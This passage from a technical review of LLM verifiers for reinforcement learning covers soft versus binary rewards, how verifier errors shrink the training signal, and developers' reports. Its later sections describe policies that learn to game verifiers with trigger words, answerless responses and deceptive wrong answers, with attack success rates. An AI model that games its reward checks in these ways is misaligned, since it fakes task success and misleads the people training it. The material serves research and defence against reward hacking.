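| | RM-7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 25.5% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 63.3% |
| | RM-7B | 25.0% | 30.3% | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 30.3% | 28.8% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| | RM-7B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

On exam questions, soft rewards outperformed binary rewards in all six comparisons in the conference paper, by 1.5 to 5.3 points (the paper's text gives 2.2 to 5.0). They did worse in both comparisons under REINFORCE++, once by only 0.1 points. The conference paper's claim that soft scoring is consistently better therefore holds only for the algorithms in its main table.

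The REINFORCE++ runs also suggest that changing the training algorithm can bring a similar improvement to soft rewards. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, switching from binary to soft rewards under REINFORCE added 3.7 points, and so did keeping binary rewards and switching to REINFORCE++. Making both changes gave a lower score than making either alone. Soft rewards may partly compensate for a noisy training algorithm, in which case they would help less with a steadier one.

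More training data made a larger difference than the choice between soft and binary rewards. In the scaling test, training on 100,000 examples with binary rewards from RM-7B gave a higher score than any soft-reward result in the table. Even the binary-reward run with 20,000 examples scored slightly higher than the soft-reward runs with 30,000 that used the same algorithm, RLOO. A gap of about two points under RLOO could therefore be chance.

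Su and colleagues write that soft rewards help most in the social sciences and humanities, where answers are less structured. Averaged over the six comparisons in their table, the gain from soft rewards was 3.9 points in the humanities, 3.5 in the social sciences (which include economics), 3.3 in science and engineering, and 2.7 in the applied sciences (which include medicine). The order fits their explanation, but the humanities have only about 300 test questions, too few to distinguish a gain of 3.9 points from one of 3.3.

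In mathematics, soft rewards did slightly worse than binary rewards in seven of the eight comparisons, and no difference exceeded 0.8 points. The preprint's explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to match, so the verifier's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 and the two rewards are nearly the same. The conference paper supports this with 3,000 soft rewards from training on mathematics, of which about 74% were below 0.1 and 17% were at least 0.9. Its counts put 8.9% in between, although its text gives 9.8%. There is no such count for the exam questions, where it would be more useful, because a large gain from soft rewards makes sense only if many of the scores were in between.

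Those figures also give a rough estimate of how often near-ties occur. If 74% of rewards are below 0.1 and four responses to a question are independent, all four rewards fall below 0.1 about 30% of the time. Responses to the same question tend to fail together, so the real share is probably higher. GRPO would magnify the small differences between rewards in these groups, which might explain why its mathematics scores fell by 0.6 and 0.8 points.

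The researchers repeated the comparison with two other policies, using RLOO. On ExamQA, soft rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score over binary rewards by 3.5 points with the large judge and 0.8 with RM-7B. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the gains were 4.8 and 2.1 points, which put it only slightly above its score with rule-based rewards. In mathematics, soft rewards from RM-7B raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score by 17.5 points, the largest difference in the study, but the policy still did better with rule-based rewards. RM-7B apparently misjudged many of this policy's answers, but its probabilities kept some information that its binary verdicts lost.

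The results on NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct can't show whether soft or binary rewards work better. The conference paper describes RM-7B's rewards there as soft, but the preprint describes them as binary and reports the same two RLOO scores, 39.8% and 44.0%.

### Word overlap as a soft reward

A reward between 0 and 1 can be computed without a language model. In their preprint, Su and colleagues also tried Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They compared it with a binary rule that checked whether the reference appeared in the answer.

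| Algorithm | ExamQA, binary rule | ExamQA, word overlap | Mathematics, binary rule | Mathematics, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 20.3% | 57.2% | 41.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0% | 21.4% | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 16.6% | 58.5% | 44.6% |

Word overlap did worse every time. In mathematics, one policy trained with it scored below the untrained model's 43.4%. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in a correct answer lower its score. Overlap can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "it depreciates", the correct answer "the currency depreciates" shares one word out of four and scores 0.25. The opposite answer, "it appreciates", shares one out of three and scores 0.33, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer.

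A proposed alternative to counting shared words is to measure the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. This would help with synonyms, but opposites such as "appreciates" and "depreciates" occur in similar contexts, so they may also have similar embeddings.

### When the probability means something

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so roughly 70% of the answers it scores at about 0.7 should be correct. A researcher can test this by sorting answers into bands by score and having people label a sample from each band. Su and colleagues don't report such a test for RM-7B.

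RM-7B's training should calibrate its scores only to the judgments of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which labelled the training examples. The cross-entropy objective moves the verifier's probability towards the share of similar examples labelled 1, so a score of 0.7 means, at best, that the larger model would accept about 70% of such answers.

An untrained verifier can be much less reliable. Soft rewards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left policies worse than the untrained model under REINFORCE and RLOO, but not under GRPO. Su and colleagues blame the low probabilities that this verifier gave to correct answers. Uniformly low probabilities wouldn't affect GRPO, because halving every reward in a group leaves its advantages unchanged. But underconfidence doesn't fully explain why the policy fell from 15% to 0.3% under RLOO, since uniformly low rewards would slow learning and leave the policy near where it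 started. The verifier probably also gave some bad answers higher probabilities than good ones, which rescaling can't correct.

If a verifier writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final verdict says little about how doubtful the case was. Once the text has concluded that two answers agree, "Yes" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was faulty. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the verifier happens to write, and measuring it takes several attempts. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 pieces of reasoning $v_1, \dots, v_{32}$ for each solution and averaged the probability of "Yes" after each:

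$$r = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question}, \text{solution}, v_k)$$

In one of their examples, a solution gives the intercept of a line as −23/2 when it should be −13. The average score over 32 judgements was 0.438. If each judgement was close to 0 or 1, about 14 of them accepted the wrong answer. A majority vote would give this solution no reward, while the soft reward would be almost half that of a correct answer. Their verifier had no reference answer, and including −13 in the prompt would have made the case easy.

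Averaging judgements takes a lot of compute. If the verifier would accept an answer half the time, the average of eight judgements has a standard error of 0.18, and the average of 32 has a standard error of 0.09. A run with 3.3 million responses would need more than 100 million judgements at 32 per response.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging also leaves systematic errors in place. Its verifier compares two attempts at a task, such as a programming job, without a reference answer. It scores each attempt by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised its accuracy at identifying the successful attempt from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming early.

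In one of their tests, a model scored the same pair of attempts 100 times on a five-point scale. Using the most likely score, the correct attempt scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. Using the average score, the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. In effect, the average broke 57 of the 88 ties correctly and 31 incorrectly. This is a single pair, but it suggests that small differences in soft scores contain some information and a lot of noise, and GRPO would magnify both.

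### Uncertainty and partial credit

A reward of 0.5 from RM-7B means that the verifier rates the answer as equally likely to match the reference or not, whereas in a partial-credit scheme it means that the answer is half right. Suppose the reference gives partial pressures of 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.3 torr for 1-propanol, and the policy gets only the first one right. A partial-credit scheme would give 0.5, but a good verifier trained on yes-or-no labels would give a soft reward close to 0 because the answer as a whole doesn't match.

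Researchers often conflate confidence that an answer is correct with the degree to which it is correct. Su and colleagues recommend soft rewards for cases where correctness is "partial or ambiguous". *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) presents a reward based on the policy's own probabilities as a measure of how correct an answer is.

Soft rewards based on probabilities of correctness affect training differently from those that give partial credit. Averaged over many answers, calibrated probabilities equal the true share of correct answers, so the policy still maximizes its reward by answering correctly. Partial credit changes the goal, because an incomplete answer receives some reward even when the verifier correctly identifies it as incomplete.

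*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit for instructions with several requirements. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, a verifier answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the share of items that pass. For example, a prompt might require a list of three points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

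The researchers work out when a checklist gives a better training signal than a single verdict on the whole response. For a complete response, it is enough that the verifier recognises met requirements at least as often as it recognises complete responses. In their measurements, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87% of met requirements but only 48% of complete responses. For a response that fails overall but meets a share $m$ of its $K$ requirements, a sufficient condition is

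$$\big(1 - q' + (p' + q' - 1)\,m\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $p'$ is the share of met requirements that the verifier accepts, $q'$ is the share of unmet requirements that it rejects, and $q$ is the share of failing responses that a single verdict rejects. The bracketed expression is the average reward for the failing response, which would ideally be 0. The term $1/(4K)$ is an upper bound on the variance if errors on different items are independent.

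For GPT-OSS-20B, $p'$ is 0.873, $q'$ is 0.717 and $q$ is 0.662. With three requirements, a response that meets one gives 0.31 on the left side of the condition and 0.34 on the right, so the condition holds. If the response meets two, the left side rises to 0.54 and the condition fails. Partial credit therefore distorts training most on near misses, which become common once a policy is fairly good.

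Dash and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The policy scored 73.9% before this training.

| Verifier | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the weaker verifier and made no clear difference with the stronger one, where the gap was three prompts. This agrees with their analysis, but the checklist changed two things at once, since it both divides the judgement into simpler questions and gives partial credit. Testing the checklist with a reward of 1 only when every item passes would have separated the two effects.

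In the Soft-SVeRL version, the policy serves as its own verifier. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps, because the policy could raise its reward by answering "yes" to more checklist items. The researchers added labelled examples, recent responses and a penalty for "yes" answers on failed responses. With these safeguards and eight votes per item, the policy's score reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

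Adding partial credit to a strict check can weaken it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in which broken output could fail a strict test and still earn 0.2 from a language-model judge. If everything else in the group earned 0, GRPO would reinforce the broken output. The paper suggests ignoring the judge's score unless the output passes the test. This closes the loophole, but a group in which every output fails then gives no training signal, as with the strict test alone.

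### Other tests from 2026

No study published in 2026 seems to have repeated Su and colleagues' comparison, in which one verifier supplied both soft and binary rewards. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September, describe no replication.

A related result comes from training without reference answers, where the policy's most common answer to a question serves as the label. Researchers added a verifier to this setup, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Using its verdicts to weight the votes still improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and test, while using them to discard answers made results worse. With a verifier that inaccurate, it makes sense to treat its verdicts as weak evidence rather than as decisions.

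Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a graded score for reasoning added to the usual binary reward for a correct answer, so groups with only wrong answers could still produce a training signal. Averaged over three runs, the policy needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach a given accuracy. But because the graded score measured the quality of the reasoning and didn't replace the binary reward, the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier should give a soft reward when it is uncertain that an answer matches the reference.

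## How verifier errors affect learning

If a verifier makes mistakes at random, its false positive and false negative rates determine how much those mistakes weaken the training signal. But real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a policy can learn to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Two verifiers with the same error rates can therefore affect training very differently, and training with a more accurate verifier can sometimes give worse results.

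### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward that a faultless checker would give, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the reward the policy actually gets. Write $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate and $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate. A correct answer earns 1 with probability $1-\rho^-$, so that is its average reward, and a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average. A single formula covers both cases:

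$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Every answer gets the first $\rho^+$, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. What remains is the difference between correct and wrong answers, which the errors have shrunk from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The hypothetical checker in the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, has a $J$ of 0.75.

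GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the result for large groups. If a share $a$ of the responses is correct, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad q = \rho^+ + J a$$

Here $q$ is the share of responses that earn a reward, so the strength of the signal depends on both $J$ and how often the policy is right.

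### Why the better checker depends on the data

Cai and colleagues reported that, on MATH-500, rules had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and a false-positive rate of 0%, which gives a $J$ of 0.896. A language-model verifier had rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, which gives a $J$ of 0.502. On web questions in many subjects, the rule-based Math-Verify had a recall of 47% and almost no false positives, so its $J$ was about 0.47. If the language model had the same error rates on those questions as on MATH-500, its $J$ would be slightly higher than Math-Verify's.

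The table puts these figures into the formula for the advantage gap.

| Checker | $J$ | Gap if the policy is right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 2.34 | 1.80 | 2.27 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Rules, web questions | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

Although the rules have the lower $J$ on web questions, they would give GRPO a stronger signal than the language model until the policy got about 60% of its answers right. A weak policy writes many wrong answers, so a lenient verifier hands out many undeserved rewards. A strict checker gives few rewards, but nearly all of them go to correct answers, and GRPO magnifies rare rewards. (In groups of eight the differences are smaller, because the strict checker often rejects a whole group, but the order stays the same.)

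If the MATH-500 percentages are shares of all 500 answers, $J$ would be between 0.80 and 0.83 for the rules and around zero or below for the language model. But Cai and colleagues trained four policies on a language model's verdicts, and three of them improved. They wouldn't have improved with a $J$ of zero, so either the percentages are true error rates for this language model or the training runs used a better verifier.

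The same arithmetic shows when a hybrid verifier is worthwhile. Suppose the rules accept a share $\rho_1$ of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the second model accepts a share $\rho_2$ of the correct answers it sees and $\phi_2$ of the wrong ones. Adding the model raises $J$ only if

$$(1-\rho_1)\,\rho_2 > \phi_2$$

For the language model above, the left side is 0.087 on MATH-500 and 0.444 on the web questions, and the right side is 0.336. Adding the model would lower $J$ from 0.90 to 0.65 on MATH-500 and raise it from 0.47 to 0.58 on the web questions. A careful verifier passes the test more easily. In mathematics, General-Verifier accepted about 86% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and about 2% of the wrong ones. If the rules have a recall of 93%, adding General-Verifier raises $J$ from 0.93 to 0.97, which may be why hybrid verifiers have brought only modest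 gains in mathematics.

### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by randomly flipping rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests determined each solution's true reward before any flip. The researchers trained five policies at each setting for 1,410 steps and measured the share of 594 new problems that the policies solved on the first attempt. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

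| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policies improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. Even a checker that rejected 70% of correct answers produced some learning.

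At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, by about eight problems out of 594. Rad and colleagues connect this with their finding that errors shrink faster late in training if there are no false negatives, but that finding implies that the run with only false positives should have done better. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. For a question that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60. Above 50% accuracy, the gap is larger with only false positives, so false negatives should do more harm to a strong policy.

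In the theory, random errors change only the speed of learning, and the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as long as $J$ is positive. The experiment couldn't test this because it ended while the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction fails if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting model, and more training doesn't make up the difference.

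Other experiments broadly agree, with some exceptions. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although $J$ was 0.4 and the model should only have learned more slowly.

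The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they are distributed across responses. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups (each group being the responses to one question) lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all eight responses to a question are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves them equal, so there is no learning signal, but reversing only one gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65. With 10% of rewards reversed independently, more than half of such groups would contain at least one reversed reward.

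Some results from Qwen models probably make noise look less harmful than it is. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

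### A theorem about false negatives

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that false negatives slow training. They measure the size of each training step by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy before and after the step:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k\big)$$

Their theorem is that $D_k$ is larger at every step with accurate rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives. It rests on a lemma and two assumptions:

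- The success rate, meaning the share of responses that earn a reward, is always higher with accurate rewards than with false negatives.
- With accurate rewards, the success rate rises at every step.
- With accurate rewards, the success rate never doubles in a single step.

The theorem's statement mentions only the first two conditions, but the proof also uses the third. The proof also needs the gap between the two success rates to be the same before and after the step, which the paper doesn't state. The no-doubling condition has to hold for the run with false negatives too, at least while its success rate is below one half. This condition could easily fail on hard questions early in training, where a success rate might go from 1% to 3%.

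The proof also differentiates a weighted sum and then drops two second-derivative terms without explanation. Those terms can be negative when the success rate is high, so the theorem needs more conditions than the paper gives.

Even a complete proof would not show anything about final accuracy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy moved, and a policy may move far by learning to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The better evidence that false negatives slow learning is the researchers' measurement of questions that gave no signal because Prime Verifier rejected every correct response.

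### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on something else, such as the format of the response or a word in it, so the policy can learn to avoid or trigger these errors.

They studied both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the exact answer and track the policy's true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with this exact checker, adding one type of error at a time.

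| Added error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning while the policy abandons the format |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy rises, then stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any response that contains a certain word | Accuracy stalls with one word and collapses with another |

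The policy avoided the systematic false negatives by changing how it wrote. For example, it learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected every answer in English.

False positives were worse because training reinforced the responses that produced them. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned a reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The policy's arithmetic stopped improving but didn't get worse, because exact answers still earned the reward too.

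Gupta and Joshi found that the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the trigger word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with the other. The first word fitted easily into ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The second came with a different way of answering, in which the policy made up its results. Training rewarded that way of answering, and the policy lost its ability to do the calculations.

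An error rate measured at the start of training gives little warning of how badly the checker can fail later. Suppose a trigger appears in 1% of wrong responses and the checker is otherwise perfect, so its $J$ is 0.99. Once the policy writes the trigger every time, the checker accepts everything and its $J$ falls to zero, even though its code hasn't changed.

GRPO can amplify such a trigger on the questions the policy finds hardest. If all eight responses to a question are wrong and the checker accepts one because of the trigger, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer in the group.

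According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments depended on how often the policy wrote the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The policy didn't learn to write a trigger that worked only half the time. A policy that never writes the trigger can't learn it either, so the same error may be harmless with one policy and disastrous with another.

Egashira and colleagues also found that an error pattern on one side of the right answer can cause a collapse, while the same pattern on both sides causes only a plateau, even though the latter produces more errors. The exact answer is still a safe target when errors fall on both sides, but when they fall on one side, a policy that aims slightly to that side is less likely to miss the accepted range, and it probably learns to do so. A chemistry verifier that accepts answers rounded up but not down could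 create a similar incentive.

### Reward hacking of real verifiers

Huang and colleagues observed reward hacking with a fine-tuned verifier, even though fine-tuning had improved its recall and precision on the answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. They used it as the second stage of a hybrid verifier. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them and graded the answers with GPT-4o.

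For about 450 steps, the verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the verifier's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had learned to give responses that contained no real answer but that the verifier accepted. On the Skywork-OR1 questions, using the fine-tuned verifier lowered the policy's average on the mathematics tests from 58.7% to 55.5%.

The three-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, didn't have this problem. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the gap didn't grow. The researchers' starting model, before fine-tuning, also showed no signs of being hacked during a training run.

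To find out why, the researchers tested the verifiers on 471 questions with 13 types of deceptive wrong answer. The table shows both each verifier's recall on answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted and the highest success rate among six representative types of attack.

| Verifier | Recall | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model | 49% | 25.5% |
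| The same model after fine-tuning | 62% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51% | 11.5% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify, 3B | 78% | 1.1% |

General-Verifier had the best recall, but several types of attack often fooled it. The policy never exploited the starting model, even though that model was nearly as easy to fool as its fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the model's weaknesses. If so, a verifier that isn't exploited in one training run may be exploited in another with a stronger policy.

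Larger verifiers were safer on average, but not reliably. The attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-Math-72B, ten times the rate for the general model of the same size. But Gupta and Joshi report that the same general model had an average false-positive rate of 66.8% in tests by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. The two sets of tests used different attacks and prompts, and the wide gap between their results means that a verifier's resistance in one setup is weak evidence of its resistance in another.

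Similar failures have happened elsewhere. In one of Yulai Zhao and colleagues' training runs, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short phrase, which contained no answer. Li, Wu and Liu trained ten policies on mathematics with a yes-or-no judge, and five collapsed into worthless outputs, most of them within about 170 steps. A developer who had trained only one policy could have seen it collapse or seen no collapse at all.

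### Remedies and their limits

Running rules first keeps the model from rejecting plainly correct answers, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. A response with no real answer fails the rules and goes to the model, which may accept it and give it a reward. The verifier that Huang and colleagues saw exploited was the second stage of such a hybrid. They recommend rules alone where the rules' recall is high, hybrids elsewhere, and, if a model is necessary, a verifier that gives only a verdict.

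If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, another remedy is to correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-\rho^+)/J$, where $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $J$ is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer receives 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. But GRPO's usual normalization would cancel the correction, because 1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. The researchers therefore use a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

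Their second method needs only the false-negative rate. In the same example, it multiplies the update by 0.2 for an accepted answer and by −0.8 for a rejected one. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

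| Policy | Untrained | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules, rejections rechecked by TinyV | Second correction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

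The correction beat plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking rejections with TinyV made three of the four policies worse than rules alone, although Xu and colleagues had found that it helped. This may be because TinyV accepts too many wrong answers. If the rules reject only 10% of correct answers, a second model that accepts more than 10% of wrong ones will lower $J$.

The second method's gain may not come from correcting errors. Its weights are the ordinary rewards minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues reply, in effect, that the constant still matters in real training, where batches are small and GRPO limits the size of its updates. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scale would help settle this, but the comparison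 doesn't include one.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the format of the answer. $J$ was positive for every format, at 0.35 or 0.75, so the policy should have improved. Its average accuracy instead fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with one correction and 31.9% with the other. The corrections can work despite some systematic errors, but nobody has tested them against errors that a policy exploits. Gupta and Joshi also report that the second method failed when the reference answers contained the same kinds of mistakes as the model's answers, even when the method used the true error rates.

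A developer can also retrain the verifier on the answers that fooled it. Li, Wu and Liu did this and cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42. Retraining also prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen on two datasets. But a fresh search found new weaknesses, with false-positive rates between 9% and 31%, so retraining may have to be repeated regularly. Training that aims only at accuracy can make a verifier easier to fool, as it did for Huang and colleagues' verifier.

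Checking the rewards against a stronger judge is cheap. GPT-4o would grade 1,000 answers for about $2, at a fifth of a cent per judgement. A developer who did this at every checkpoint could stop training when the verifier's rewards began to diverge from GPT-4o's grades, and go back to an earlier version of the policy. This check detects reward hacking only after it has started, and it fails if both models wrongly accept the same answers.

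Using the trusted judge for some of the rewards can help prevent the damage, but it may require many judgements. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, giving exact rewards at every tenth step was enough to make learning delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing a collapse required exact rewards at every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger.

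### How well test accuracy predicts training results

Training with a very inaccurate judge seems to make a policy worse. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from the *VerifyBench* paper by Yan and colleagues in which judges with accuracies of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. The outcome between 81% and 92% is unknown, and many small verifiers fall in that range.

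It is odd that an 81% judge did harm, because Rad and colleagues' policies improved even when $J$ was 0.3. If the accuracies come from a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, like the paper's main test, then $J$ is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.62 for an 81% judge and 0.84 for a 92% judge. The weaker judges' errors must have been more harmful than random ones, or more frequent on the policy's answers than on the test. In either case, the 81% threshold would not carry over to another judge or policy.

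Among better verifiers, accuracy is a poor predictor of training gains. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but added only 0.8 points when its developers used it for rewards. Huang and colleagues found the same mismatch between test results and training results.

A verifier's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. One study in the survey tested a verifier that had no reference answers on responses from increasingly strong models. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%, probably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. A reference answer should reduce this effect, but researchers haven't measured the reduction during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend estimating both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

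## What model developers report about their own training

Technical reports show which checkers developers trusted enough to use in a large training run. They rarely show how much the checker contributed, because a new model usually comes with new data and a changed algorithm. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published reasoning models trained with different kinds of checkers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards and scored 77.9% on the AIME. Moonshot AI used a model-based verifier for mathematics, and *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 77.5%. The similar scores don't show that the checkers were equally good, because the companies also used different base models, questions and algorithms.

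### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek had used a model-based verifier itself only a month earlier. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reports that it used rules wherever it could, because they are hard to manipulate, and a reward model to judge whether responses matched free-form reference answers. It trained the reward model on the reasoning behind each score as well as the score, which DeepSeek says reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

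For R1, DeepSeek gave up neural reward models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the reward hacking DeepSeek had seen, the resources needed to retrain such models, and the complexity they add. The need for retraining is a serious objection if it arises every time the policy finds a new weakness in the verifier.

The hacking DeepSeek documents is weaker evidence against verifiers, because the reward model involved was trained on preferences and scored answers without a reference. The company found that using preference rewards for longer could lead to hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage. Policies have also hacked verifiers that had references, but a reference rules out some answers that merely sound good.

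DeepSeek used a language model as a judge when it prepared data for R1. The company sampled several responses per question from a partly trained model, kept the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for the next model to imitate. Where rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference, wrote an analysis, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The published prompt defines "correct" as free of any errors or omissions and "incorrect" as containing major errors, so an answer with one minor error fits neither definition.

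A judge's mistakes do less harm when it filters data than when the same judge provides the reward. If it accepts a wrong answer while filtering, one bad example enters the dataset. In reinforcement learning, accepting that answer would make the policy more likely to write similar ones, so the judge would have to grade more of them.

DeepSeek may also have had less need for a verifier than other developers. Mathematics makes up 49% of the roughly 805,000 examples in the final imitation set, code 26%, and other science and engineering questions just over 1%. If its reinforcement learning questions had a similar mix, rules could check the answers to nearly all of them.

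Moonshot trained its verifier for Kimi k1.5, a reward model that reasons before judging a mathematics answer, on about 800,000 examples. That is five times as many as Su and colleagues used for RM-7B, even though Moonshot's examples covered only mathematics. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists two sources of reward for Kimi k1.5: an outcome reward model, which scores the final result, and a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement.

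### ByteDance's two verifiers

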